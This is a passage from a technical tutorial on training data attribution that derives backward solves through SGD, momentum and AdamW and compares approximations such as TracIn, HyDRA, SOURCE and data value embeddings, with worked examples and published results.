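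We can also keep the full error signal and use a random batch for each VJP, scaled up to represent the whole dataset. If the batches are independent, the expected value of $Gh$ is correct. But the JVP still has to update every training output, so this saves at most about half the work and none of the memory. It also adds noise, and conjugate gradients works poorly with noise. To use the transpose check, we would have to store the batches from the forward solve and reuse them in the backward solve.

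The other option is to reduce the number of outputs per example. Choosing one test output or a weighted sum of test outputs only selects which part of $G$ to compute, but dropping training outputs changes the equation, because the dropped outputs also affect the weights and therefore the outputs we keep.

Some researchers use the kernel of a single class score, or of the sum of all the scores. Novak and colleagues call this a pseudo-kernel and warn that it makes the resulting predictions about trainability and generalisation less reliable. They describe the summed version as the sum of the full kernel's diagonal blocks. In fact it also includes the off-diagonal blocks, since

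$$\Big(\sum_c J_c\Big)\Big(\sum_{c'} J_{c'}\Big)^{\top} = \sum_{c,c'} J_c\,J_{c'}^{\top}$$

where $J_c$ is the Jacobian of the scores for class $c$.

Summing the scores works especially badly for a transfer solve under cross-entropy. The error signal for an example is its predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, divided by $n$. The probabilities and the label each add up to 1, so the entries of the error signal add up to zero. If we keep only the sum, the solve starts from zero and predicts no change.

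Keeping only the correct token's score is better, but it still discards half of the error signal, measured by absolute size. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, the error before dividing by $n$ is $-0.7$ on that token and a total of $+0.7$ spread over the other 49,999. We could also keep the few most probable tokens, which works when the model's predictions are concentrated but not early in training, when they are spread over the whole vocabulary.

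An influence solve avoids this problem because it carries a vector with one entry per weight. For a model with a billion weights, that vector takes four gigabytes, regardless of the size of the training set.

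## The backward solve for SGD, momentum and Adam

Unlike gradient flow, real training takes finite steps, each on a small random batch. If we record those steps, we can differentiate through them. This method, called the discrete adjoint, gives the exact derivative of the actual run, apart from rounding error.

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), step $k$ uses a batch $S_k$ of $b$ examples. Let $L_k$ be the average loss on that batch, so that $w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta_k\nabla L_k(w_k)$. We turn example $j$ down by $\lambda$ wherever it appears and leave the batches otherwise unchanged. Differentiating the update gives

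$$v_{k+1} = (\text{identity} - \eta_k H_k)\,v_k + \frac{\eta_k}{b}\nabla\ell_j(w_k) \quad\text{if } j \in S_k$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of $L_k$ at $w_k$. At steps that don't use example $j$, the last term is absent.

For the backward solve, let $a_k$ be the derivative of the final value of $f$ with respect to the weights at step $k$. By the chain rule,

$$a_N = \nabla f(w_N), \qquad a_k = (\text{identity} - \eta_k H_k)\,a_{k+1}$$

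The inner product $\langle a_k, v_k\rangle$ changes only at steps that use the example, so

$$\text{influence of } j \text{ on } f = \sum_{k:\,j\in S_k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\big\langle a_{k+1}, \nabla\ell_j(w_k)\big\rangle$$

The gradient at $w_k$ goes with $a_{k+1}$ because its effect first appears in $w_{k+1}$.

Suppose a model has one weight $w$, which starts at 0, and the loss is $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$. Example A has label $y=1$ and example B has label $y=0$. We train on A, then B, then A again, with $\eta = 0.5$. The curvature is 1, so each backward step halves $a$.

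| Step | Example | Weight before | Gradient | $a_{k+1}$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 1 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | A | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.375 |

The run ends at a weight of 0.625. Removing B would change the final weight by exactly its influence, 0.125, because the loss is quadratic and the run uses B only once. A's influence is −0.5, but removing A lowers the final weight by 0.625. The two numbers differ because the second use of A partly makes up for a reduction in the first, and this compensation disappears when both uses are removed.

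Minibatches also make the solve cheaper. Each backward step processes only one batch, whereas the gradient-flow version sweeps the whole training set.

### From hyperparameters to training examples

This recursion was first used on a large scale to tune training settings. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) differentiated the result of training with respect to its settings. In one experiment they optimised 800 learning rates, with a separate rate for each step and each layer's weights and biases. In another they treated the pixels of ten blank images as settings and learned an entire training set for handwritten digits. They pointed out that the weights on training examples could be handled the same way.

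Hara, Nitanda and Maehara applied the recursion to that problem in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019). They defined the SGD-influence of an example as the change in the weights when SGD repeats the same batches without that example, and estimated this change with the sum above.

Their theorems guarantee little about the estimate's accuracy. For convex losses, the bound on the error is at least 1.4 times their bound on the true effect, so estimating zero effect for every example would have a better guarantee. For neural networks, the error bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

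The experiments are more encouraging. Hara and colleagues trained small models on 200 examples, so that they could retrain without each one in turn. The Kendall rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing an example was 0.93 to 0.95 for logistic regression and 0.45 to 0.75 for networks with two layers of eight units. With larger image classifiers, removing up to 100 of the examples that the method flagged significantly lowered the test error.

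Retracing only the last of 20 epochs (passes through the data) worked about as well as retracing all of them. But the main experiment left out the flagged examples only in the last epoch, so it was a weak test of influence from earlier in training.

### When the differential equation gives the wrong answer

With a step size of 0.1, each backward step multiplies the component of $a$ along a direction of curvature 5 by $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. The differential equation gives a factor of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$ over the same interval. The influence of early steps fades in both cases, but somewhat faster with the discrete steps.

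At a curvature of 21, each step multiplies the discrete solution by −1.1 and the solution of the differential equation by 0.122. Over 100 steps, the discrete solution grows by a factor of about 14,000, changing sign at every step, while the solution of the differential equation shrinks by a factor of about $10^{91}$. The discrete solution grows when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, here 20, because each step then lands farther from the minimum than it started, on the other side.

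Real training reaches this boundary. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) reported that in full-batch training the largest curvature tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then stay near it. Training does not diverge because a growing oscillation moves the weights to places where the curvature is lower.

Near the edge, a small difference in curvature has a large effect on the backward solve. If the curvature in one direction stays at 20.2 for 1,000 steps, $a$ grows by a factor of $4\times10^8$ in that direction, whereas at 19.8 it shrinks to $2\times10^{-9}$ of its size. The differential equation predicts that $a$ shrinks to essentially zero in both cases.

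A huge discrete derivative can be correct but useless, because it may hold only for changes far smaller than removing an example. Maclaurin and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps at a range of learning rates. At high rates, the derivative of the final loss no longer indicated whether the loss would rise or fall after a change of any appreciable size.

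We can differentiate the solver's discrete steps, as above, or derive the continuous backward equation, called the adjoint equation, and solve it numerically. For gradient descent, both methods give the same answer if the backward solve uses Euler's method with the original step sizes and evaluates each Hessian at $w_k$. A general-purpose solver that picks its own steps would instead converge to the gradient-flow answer as its accuracy increased. In the example with curvature 21, that answer is 0.122, while differentiating the discrete steps gives −1.1.

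Xu, Chen and Li (2023), in *Correcting Auto-Differentiation in Neural-ODE Training*, prefer the opposite approach in a different setting. They find that automatic differentiation gives badly oscillating gradients for several higher-order solvers in networks whose layers approximate a differential equation.

The midpoint method evaluates the layer function at the start of each step only to find the midpoint, then takes the full step using the midpoint value. The parameters at the midpoint therefore get nearly all of the derivative, and those at the start get almost none. These derivatives are correct for the discrete network, but they don't look like samples of a smooth function of time.

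Xu and colleagues correct them because they want the gradient of the differential equation. In training data attribution, we want the uncorrected derivative, because the discrete run produced the network and gradient flow approximates that run.

### Momentum needs a second vector

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average. Write $\xi_k = \nabla L_k(w_k)$ for the batch gradient. Then

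$$m_{k+1} = \beta m_k + (1-\beta)\,\xi_k, \qquad w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta_k m_{k+1}$$

The weights alone no longer determine the rest of the run, because later steps also depend on $m_k$. We add $m_k$ to the state and carry a second backward vector $c_k$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $m_k$, starting from $c_N = 0$.

It helps to compute the derivative of $f$ with respect to the batch gradient as well. Call this $s_k$:

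$$\begin{aligned}
s_k &= (1-\beta)\,(c_{k+1} - \eta_k a_{k+1})\\
a_k &= a_{k+1} + H_k s_k\\
c_k &= \beta\,(c_{k+1} - \eta_k a_{k+1})
\end{aligned}$$

Turning an example down removes part of the batch gradient, so its influence is

$$-\frac1b\sum_{k:\,j\in S_k}\big\langle s_k, \nabla\ell_j(w_k)\big\rangle$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives $s_k = -\eta_k a_{k+1}$ and brings back the SGD formulas.

Using the SGD recursion on a momentum run can give badly wrong results. At step size 0.1 and curvature 21, it gives growth by a factor of 14,000 over 100 steps. With $\beta = 0.9$, the enlarged recursion instead gives an oscillation that shrinks by about 5% per step, to around half a percent of its initial size over the same 100 steps. This form of momentum is stable up to a curvature of $38/\eta$.

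### Adam needs a third

Adam also keeps a running average $\nu_k$ of the squared gradient, and uses it to give each weight its own step size. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adds weight decay at a rate $\omega$. With squares, roots and divisions taken entry by entry, the update is

$$\nu_{k+1} = \beta_2\nu_k + (1-\beta_2)\,\xi_k^2, \qquad w_{k+1} = (1-\eta_k\omega)\,w_k - \eta_k\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat\nu}+\varepsilon}$$

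The average $m$ works as before, with $\beta_1$ in place of $\beta$. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them with $\hat m = m_{k+1}/(1-\beta_1^{k+1})$ and $\hat\nu = \nu_{k+1}/(1-\beta_2^{k+1})$.

The backward solve now carries three vectors, with $d_k$ for the derivative with respect to $\nu_k$ and $d_N = 0$. Each step first passes back through the weight update:

$$\begin{aligned}
c' &= c_{k+1} - \frac{\eta_k}{1-\beta_1^{k+1}}\,\frac{a_{k+1}}{\sqrt{\hat\nu}+\varepsilon}\\
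d' &= d_{k+1} + \frac{\eta_k}{1-\beta_2^{k+1}}\,\frac{\hat m\,a_{k+1}}{2\sqrt{\hat\nu}\,(\sqrt{\hat\nu}+\varepsilon)^2}
\end{aligned}$$

It then passes through the averages and the gradient:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_k &= (1-\beta_1)\,c' + 2(1-\beta_2)\,\xi_k\,d'\\
a_k &= (1-\eta_k\omega)\,a_{k+1} + H_k s_k\\
c_k &= \beta_1 c', \qquad d_k = \beta_2 d'
\end{aligned}$$

The influence formula in terms of $s_k$ doesn't change. There is still only one Hessian-vector product per step, so the extra work is small.

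Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived the forward recursion for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, and these equations are its transpose. They trained models with AdamW and tested this recursion and the SGD recursion against the true effect of leaving an example out of one batch, which they measured by replaying the rest of the run. The table gives some of their Spearman rank correlations.

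| Model | Learning rate | AdamW recursion | SGD recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small image classifier | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but at high learning rates even the AdamW scores were poor. Part of the reason is that a derivative only approximates the effect of removing an example, and the error can grow over later steps. For the small classifiers, the correlation within a batch was nearly perfect for steps close to the end of training, at all three learning rates tested. Deng and colleagues also replaced the Hessian with an approximation that takes less compute, so we can't tell from the low scores how well the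 exact recursion would do.

### Adam's square root near zero

The formula for $d'$ divides by $\sqrt{\hat\nu}$. A weight that has never received a gradient, such as the entry for a word that hasn't yet appeared, has $\hat m = \hat\nu = 0$, so the computer evaluates $0/0$. The next Hessian-vector product can spread this undefined value to every other weight.

Small gradients cause trouble too. On Adam's first step, $\hat m = \xi$ and $\hat\nu = \xi^2$, so a weight moves by $\eta\,\xi/(|\xi|+\varepsilon)$. This is almost a pure sign function, with slope

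$$\frac{\eta\,\varepsilon}{(|\xi|+\varepsilon)^2}$$

For the common choice $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the slope is $0.01\,\eta$ at a gradient of $10^{-3}$ and $10^8\,\eta$ at a gradient of zero. The larger slope is correct, but it applies only to changes in the gradient smaller than about $10^{-8}$.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ inside the square root, which makes the denominator $\sqrt{\hat\nu+\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}+\varepsilon$. Its value for fine-tuning a language model, $10^{-7}$, lowers the steepest slope from $10^8\,\eta$ to about $3{,}200\,\eta$. Its value for an image-and-text model, $10^{-17}$, prevents division by zero but hardly changes the slope if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$.

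The constant has to be in the training run as well as in the backward solve; otherwise the result is not the derivative of that run. The constant also changes how the model learns. With $\varepsilon_{\text{root}} = 10^{-7}$, a weight whose gradient stays at $10^{-4}$ moves at 30% of its usual speed.

### Getting the path back

For a model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, storing the weights from 10,000 steps as 32-bit numbers takes about 5 terabytes. Saving every hundredth step and recomputing the steps in between, as described earlier, reduces this to about 100 gigabytes but requires one extra training run. With Adam, we must also save the two running averages, which triples the storage.

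We can save more memory by checkpointing within each stretch. Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment into $k$ shorter ones, and repeats this until it reaches single steps. The saved states form a tree with $k$ branches at every node. The algorithm visits the tree from right to left and deletes states once the backward solve has passed them.

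| Branches $k$ | Levels | Sets of weights held | Storage | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 5 TB | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 99 GB | 1 |
| 22 | 3 | 66 | 33 GB | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 20 GB | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 | 14 GB | 13 |

These counts of extra runs hold if the original run saved the first level of checkpoints. The first few levels give most of the reduction in storage, so a binary tree is rarely worth its extra computation at this size. MAGIC, a later attribution method, relies on the same kind of replay.

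Replay works only if training is deterministic. The replayed steps need the same batches in the same order, the same image crops, and the same outcomes for any other random choices. Even then, graphics processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In a direction that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, an error of $10^{-7}$ becomes 0.001 after 100 steps and 19 after 200, if nothing else limits it. Restarting from a checkpoint removes the accumulated error, and comparing the end of each replayed stretch with the next checkpoint shows whether the replay was exact.

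### Running training in reverse

Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing the path by running momentum backwards. From $w_{k+1}$ and $m_{k+1}$ we can recover

$$w_k = w_{k+1} + \eta_k m_{k+1}, \qquad m_k = \frac{m_{k+1} - (1-\beta)\,\xi_k}{\beta}$$

We find the old weights first, compute the batch gradient at those weights, and then solve for the old average. With exact arithmetic, we can do this without storing the path.

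Reversing the momentum updates fails in ordinary arithmetic because rounding in the forward run loses information that the reverse run needs, and each division by $\beta$ magnifies the resulting error. At $\beta = 0.9$, an error grows by a factor of about 38,000 in 100 steps.

They store the numbers as integers and save the information that multiplication would otherwise lose. Suppose we multiply by 9/10. The ten integers from 50 to 59 must map to the nine integers from 45 to 53, so two of them share a result. The algorithm divides by 10, multiplies the quotient by 9 and adds the remainder, counting a remainder of 9 as 0. It sends 57 to 52, and we can recover 57 from 52 without storing anything else. Both 50 and 59 go to 45, so a separate buffer records 0 for 50 and 1 for 59.

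On average this stores $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits per weight per step, or 0.15 bits for $\beta = 0.9$. For the 124-million-weight model, storing these bits for 10,000 steps without repeating the run would take about 24 gigabytes at $\beta = 0.9$ and about 4.5 gigabytes at $\beta = 0.98$.

The method requires fixed-point arithmetic, which standard training software doesn't use. It also doesn't work for SGD without momentum, because recovering $w_k$ means solving $w_k - \eta\nabla L_k(w_k) = w_{k+1}$, which may have several solutions. Adam can in principle be reversed, since its new averages determine the weight change. For most training code, though, checkpoints are simpler.

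### Choosing a run whose derivative is useful

Engstrom and colleagues define a metagradient as the derivative of a training result with respect to any setting of the run, including the weights on the data. They found that the metagradients of ordinary training runs were often infinite and generally didn't help in choosing better settings, so they changed the training procedure until its result varied more smoothly.

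To measure smoothness, they pick a random change to the data and train three times, with none of the change, with a small amount $h$, and with $2h$. Call the final weights $w^{(0)}$, $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$. A weight responds consistently if it moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. The score averages this agreement over the weights, giving more importance to those that moved further overall:

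$$\widehat S = \frac{\sum_i |w^{(2)}_i - w^{(0)}_i|\;\mathrm{sign}(w^{(1)}_i - w^{(0)}_i)\;\mathrm{sign}(w^{(2)}_i - w^{(1)}_i)}{\sum_i |w^{(2)}_i - w^{(0)}_i|}$$

A score of 1 means that every weight kept its direction. If the three runs end in unrelated places, the score should be close to zero. The middle run's value then falls between the other two only a third of the time, but when it does, the other two are on average twice as far apart as when it doesn't, so the two cases cancel.

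The score does not depend on the size of the response. A weight that moves by 1 and then by 100 counts as perfectly consistent, even though a derivative estimated from the first move would predict the second very poorly.

On a small image classifier, widening the network, placing batch normalisation before the activation functions and scaling down the final outputs all raised the score, with a small loss of accuracy. Using metagradients to change the training images worked better in setups with higher scores.

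With these adjustments, Engstrom and colleagues lowered a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. The altered images also lowered the accuracy of an ordinary, unsmoothed classifier from 92.8% to 82.6%, so their effect was not limited to the training run used to compute the metagradient.

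They also used metagradients to choose training data. In DataComp-small, a competition for selecting image-and-text data, their selection improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on random data. For a language model with two billion weights, selecting the fine-tuning data this way raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks.

The data-selection results don't show that a backward solve through a whole large run is reliable. Both experiments estimate the effect of giving an example extra weight at a single step near the end. For DataComp this was step 2,800 of 3,125, so the backward solve covers only about 325 steps. The language-model experiment goes back 150 steps and trains a small set of added weights, which makes the stored states much smaller than the model. The image-poisoning experiment is a better test of a full-run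 solve, but it uses a small network trained for 12 epochs.

### When the model chooses its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, a policy acts in an environment, trains on the resulting experiences, and then acts again. If we reduce the weight of one experience, the policy changes, and so do the experiences it collects later. But the backward solve for SGD assumes that these later experiences stay the same.

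Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, add the missing dependence for PPO, a common algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and taking several gradient steps on it. Their recursion runs forwards, so we transpose it. Within a round, the backward solve is the same as for SGD. When it reaches the start of the round, where the policy collected the data, it adds one more term:

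$$a \leftarrow a - \sum_x \text{infl}(x)\;\nabla_w\log\pi_w(x)$$

The sum is over all uses of the round's samples. The influence of one use of sample $x$ is $\text{infl}(x) = \tfrac{\eta}{b}\langle a, \nabla\ell(x)\rangle$, with $a$ taken just after the step that uses $x$. The policy's probability of the sampled action is $\pi_w(x)$, and we take its gradient at the weights used to collect the data.

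The backward solve has already computed these influences, so the extra term takes only one more VJP. If a sample lowered $f$, a nudge that makes the sample more likely also lowers $f$, which explains the minus sign.

With this term, the result estimates how the average update would change if the policy collected new data, and is no longer the exact derivative of one recorded run. Using the action's probability also leaves out the policy's effect on which situations it encounters.

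The added term is also incomplete. PPO divides each sample's contribution by the probability that the data-collecting policy gave to the action. If that policy had chosen an action more often, the action would appear more often, which the term includes, but each appearance would count for less, which the term leaves out. For the main part of the PPO loss, these two effects cancel on average, provided that the situations and the estimated values of the actions stay fixed.

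Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect stays small relative to the rest under certain conditions, including a learning rate that falls from round to round. Their bound on the relative error depends strongly on a constant $\alpha$ that combines the learning rate with the size of the gradients. Over ten rounds, the bound is 39% if $\alpha = 0.1$ and 2,600% if $\alpha = 1$.

Tests on two simulated robots compared the recursion with and without the extra term. The LDS was 0.192 against 0.191 on one robot and 0.218 for both versions on the other. A simpler method that ignores later training scored 0.055 and 0.138. The tests covered only two consecutive rounds, so the changed policy collected new data only once. Because of this and the cancellation in PPO, we can infer little from the nearly equal scores about the sampling effect over a long run.

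Their data-selection method, RINSE, drops the extra term. It trains for up to five rounds, scores the experiences, returns to the start of the window and trains again without the most harmful ones. Across six environments, it needed 25% to 55% less experience than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. But training twice takes time, and RINSE was slower overall in two of the six environments.

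## Cheaper approximations of the backward solve

An exact backward solve takes a Hessian-vector product at every step and needs the weights from the whole run, and we have to repeat it for each prediction. Cheaper methods simplify one part of the calculation, the propagator. For SGD, the influence written out in full is

$$\text{influence of } j \text{ on } f = \sum_{k:\,j\in S_k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\big\langle \nabla f(w_N),\, P_k\,\nabla\ell_j(w_k)\big\rangle$$

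$$P_k = (\text{identity}-\eta_{N-1}H_{N-1})\cdots(\text{identity}-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})$$

Here $P_k$ maps a small change in the weights just after step $k$ to the resulting change at the end of the run. For the last step, $P_k$ is the identity.

### Leaving the propagator out

The simplest approximation replaces every $P_k$ with the identity, as if later training had no effect on an earlier change to the weights.

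We train a model with one weight for two steps, first on example A and then on an identical example B. The weight $w$ starts at 0, the loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step moves the weight to 0.5 and the second moves it to 0.75. If we remove either example, one step remains and the weight ends at 0.5, so each removal lowers the final weight by 0.25.

The full formula gives the same result. The gradient on A is −1 and the curvature is 1, so $P_0 = 0.5$ and the influence of A is $0.5\times0.5\times(-1) = -0.25$. The gradient on B is −0.5 and no step follows it, so its influence is $0.5\times(-0.5) = -0.25$. With the identity in place of $P_0$, the influence of A becomes −0.5, twice the correct value, because the identity leaves out how the step on B compensates for removing A. Without A, that step would start farther from the target and move the weight by 0.5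 instead of 0.25.

The error compounds over a long run. If each later step shrinks a change by 1%, only 0.66% of it remains after 500 steps, so the identity approximation overestimates the influence by a factor of about 150. Where the curvature is negative, it underestimates the influence.

HyDRA, which Yuanyuan Chen and four co-authors published in 2021, carries the forward sensitivity $v_j$ of each training example through the run. For 50,000 examples and ten million weights, these vectors take 2 terabytes, and each needs its own Hessian-vector product at every step. The fast version, which *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* describes and tests, sets the Hessian to zero. Then $v_j$ is just a running sum of gradients, and the influence is

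$$\sum_{k:\,j\in S_k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\big\langle \nabla f(w_N),\,\nabla\ell_j(w_k)\big\rangle$$

This is the full formula with $P_k$ equal to the identity. We still need the weights from every step, but the test gradient is the same throughout, so we can process the steps in any order or in parallel.

TracIn is older and makes one more change. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, take the test gradient at the same step as the training gradient:

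$$\sum_{k:\,j\in S_k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\big\langle \nabla f(w_k),\,\nabla\ell_j(w_k)\big\rangle$$

To first order, each term is the amount by which example $j$ lowered $f$ at that step. Adding the terms for all examples and steps gives roughly the total fall in $f$ during training. As the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks the model during training, whereas most other methods estimate what would happen if the training set changed.

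The two questions can have very different answers. In the two-step model, let $f$ be the loss on a test example identical to A and B:

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| HyDRA, fast version | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Actual rise in loss on removal | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Most of the fall in the test loss happened during the step on A, as the TracIn scores indicate. But training on B alone would have produced most of that fall.

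TracIn and fast HyDRA can also miss an influence completely. In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, the first example affects the test output only through the second example. The first example's gradient is always orthogonal to the test gradient, so both methods give it a score of zero.

In practice, people compute TracIn from a few saved checkpoints. With six checkpoints of a network with ten million weights, this takes 240 megabytes of storage and six gradients per training example, with no Hessian-vector products. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that the checkpoint version assumes training uses every example once between checkpoints, and that it can overrate outliers with large gradients. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. If training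 uses each example only once, an example's gradient at a checkpoint thousands of steps later may differ greatly from the gradient that updated the weights.

### SOURCE: constant curvature within a segment

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the propagator but divides the run into a few segments. Within a segment of $K$ steps, it treats the learning rate $\bar\eta$, the Hessian $\bar H$ and each example's gradient $\bar g_j$ as constant. It also averages over the random choice of batches, so that each example has a chance of $b/n$ of appearing at each step. The expected effect of the segment on the weights is then a geometric series:

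$$\frac{\bar\eta}{n}\sum_{m=0}^{K-1}(\text{identity}-\bar\eta\bar H)^m\,\bar g_j \;\approx\; \frac1n\,(\text{identity}-S)\,\bar H^{-1}\bar g_j, \qquad S = e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$$

The matrix $S$ is the propagator for the whole segment. To get the effect at the end of the run, we multiply by the propagators of the segments that follow:

$$\text{influence of } j \text{ on } f \approx \frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\langle\nabla f(w_N),\; S_L\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,(\text{identity}-S_\ell)\,\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_{j,\ell}\big\rangle$$

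Suppose a segment has 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. Along a direction of curvature 1, the factor that multiplies the gradient is 1.0, because training has almost erased the earlier changes. Along a direction of curvature 0.01, the factor is 9.5, close to the 10 that adding up the steps with no decay would give. An inverse Hessian would give 100 in that direction, but the weights would need far more than 100 steps to move that far. With a single segment, the formula is close to an influence function at the final weights with a small constant added to the curvature.

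SOURCE ignores the order of examples within a segment. If each step shrinks a change by 1% and the segment has 500 steps, an example used at the first step keeps 0.7% of its initial effect, and one used at the last step keeps all of it. SOURCE gives both about 20%. This average is reasonable when the model is trained on each example many times, but poor for a language model trained on each text once. Using more segments reduces the error but requires more checkpoints and computation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points to a further assumption, that the curvature and the gradients at different steps are independent.

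To compute the exponential, Bae and colleagues use EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the Gauss–Newton matrix that also provides its eigenvectors. Since this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, $S$ cannot amplify a change to the weights. This keeps the calculation from diverging, but it also misses real growth, such as the growth early in the run of the one-weight model with a changing kernel.

EK-FAC also treats each layer separately. If the weights in the two-weight model were in different layers, SOURCE would drop the part of the Hessian that connects them and give the first example a score of zero, as TracIn does.

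Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. They saved six checkpoints per run and grouped them into three segments, so SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function at the final weights. They measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on random halves of the training data. The table shows their results for a three-layer network trained on about 10% of FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The second column averages each method's scores over ten trained networks.

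| Method | LDS, one network | LDS, ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HyDRA, fast version | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function at final weights | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaging the weights in each segment | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

HyDRA used the gradients from every step and SOURCE used only six checkpoints, yet HyDRA's LDS with one network was about a third of SOURCE's. On this task, including the curvature mattered more than using every step. But the test suits SOURCE, because Bae and colleagues averaged the retrained outputs over ten random seeds, and knowing the exact order of the batches in one run helps little in predicting that average.

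SOURCE also did best when Bae and colleagues trained for only three epochs on data with 30% of the targets or labels corrupted. In this setting the influence function did worse than TracIn, presumably because the weights were still far from a minimum. These older results come from models of at most 120 million weights. The comparison didn't include an exact backward solve, so we can't tell how much accuracy the approximations lose.

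### Data value embedding: keeping the order of steps

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, keep a separate propagator for each step. For every use of a training example, they compute a vector that they call its data value embedding:

$$e_{k,j} = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\,P_k\,\nabla\ell_j(w_k)$$

The inner product of this vector with $\nabla f(w_N)$ is the influence of that use of the example on $f$. The embedding doesn't depend on $f$, so one backward pass over the run covers all examples and any $f$ chosen later. An exact backward solve must be rerun for each new $f$.

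The difficulty is that we now need the propagator itself, not just its product with one vector. Wang and colleagues make this possible by replacing each Hessian with an average of outer products of the training gradients:

$$H_k \approx \frac1b\sum_{i\in S_k}\nabla\ell_i(w_k)\,\nabla\ell_i(w_k)^{\top}$$

Let $M_k = \text{identity} - P_k$, the part of a change that later training removes. Expanding the product that defines $P_k$ and substituting the approximation gives

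$$M_k \approx \sum_{l>k}\sum_{i\in S_l} e_{l,i}\,\nabla\ell_i(w_l)^{\top}, \qquad e_{k,j} = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\,(\text{identity}-M_k)\,\nabla\ell_j(w_k)$$

We begin at the last step with $M = 0$, compute the embeddings for that batch, add their outer products to $M$ and move back one step. The only inputs are gradients, which we can log during training. Later examples reduce the embedding of example $j$ if their gradients are similar to its gradient.

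For ten million weights, $M$ would have $10^{14}$ entries. Wang and colleagues therefore use random matrices to reduce each layer's gradient to 1,024 numbers, and run the recursion separately for each layer. Each layer's $M$ then has about a million entries, but the method ignores interactions between layers, as SOURCE does.

The outer products can be a poor substitute for the curvature. They differ from the Gauss–Newton matrix $J_S^{\top}B\,J_S$ of the earlier sections, although Wang and colleagues call them a Gauss–Newton approximation. In logistic regression, if the model gives an example's correct label the probability $p$, the example's true curvature is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and its outer product to $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.99$ the outer product is 99 times too small, and at $p = 0.1$ it is nine times too large. Once the model fits most of the data well, $M$ is therefore too small and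 the estimated influence of early examples is too large. The same problem appears under squared loss in the two-step calculation, where the method gives A an influence of −0.44, much closer to the −0.5 from ignoring the propagator than to the correct −0.25.

Wang and colleagues prove that the error of the underlying derivative, compared with actual removal, stays below a constant that does not depend on the run's length $T$. But they assume a learning rate of $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ at step $t$, so the learning rates sum to about $2C$ for any $T$, and a longer run adds steps without adding training. The effect of removing one example from one step also shrinks as $T$ grows, so for a long enough run the bound is larger than the effect it applies to.

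They tested the estimates' accuracy on small networks trained with SGD on 10% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They retrained without each of 100 examples, keeping the order of the batches. For a small convolutional network, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.818 when they removed an example from the last epoch only, and 0.682 when they removed it from all ten epochs. Removal from the last epoch is the easier test because few steps follow it. For a fully connected network, the embeddings also had a high correlation, while influence functions at the final weights had almost none. They used full gradients for this network, so that test doesn't measure the error from random projection.

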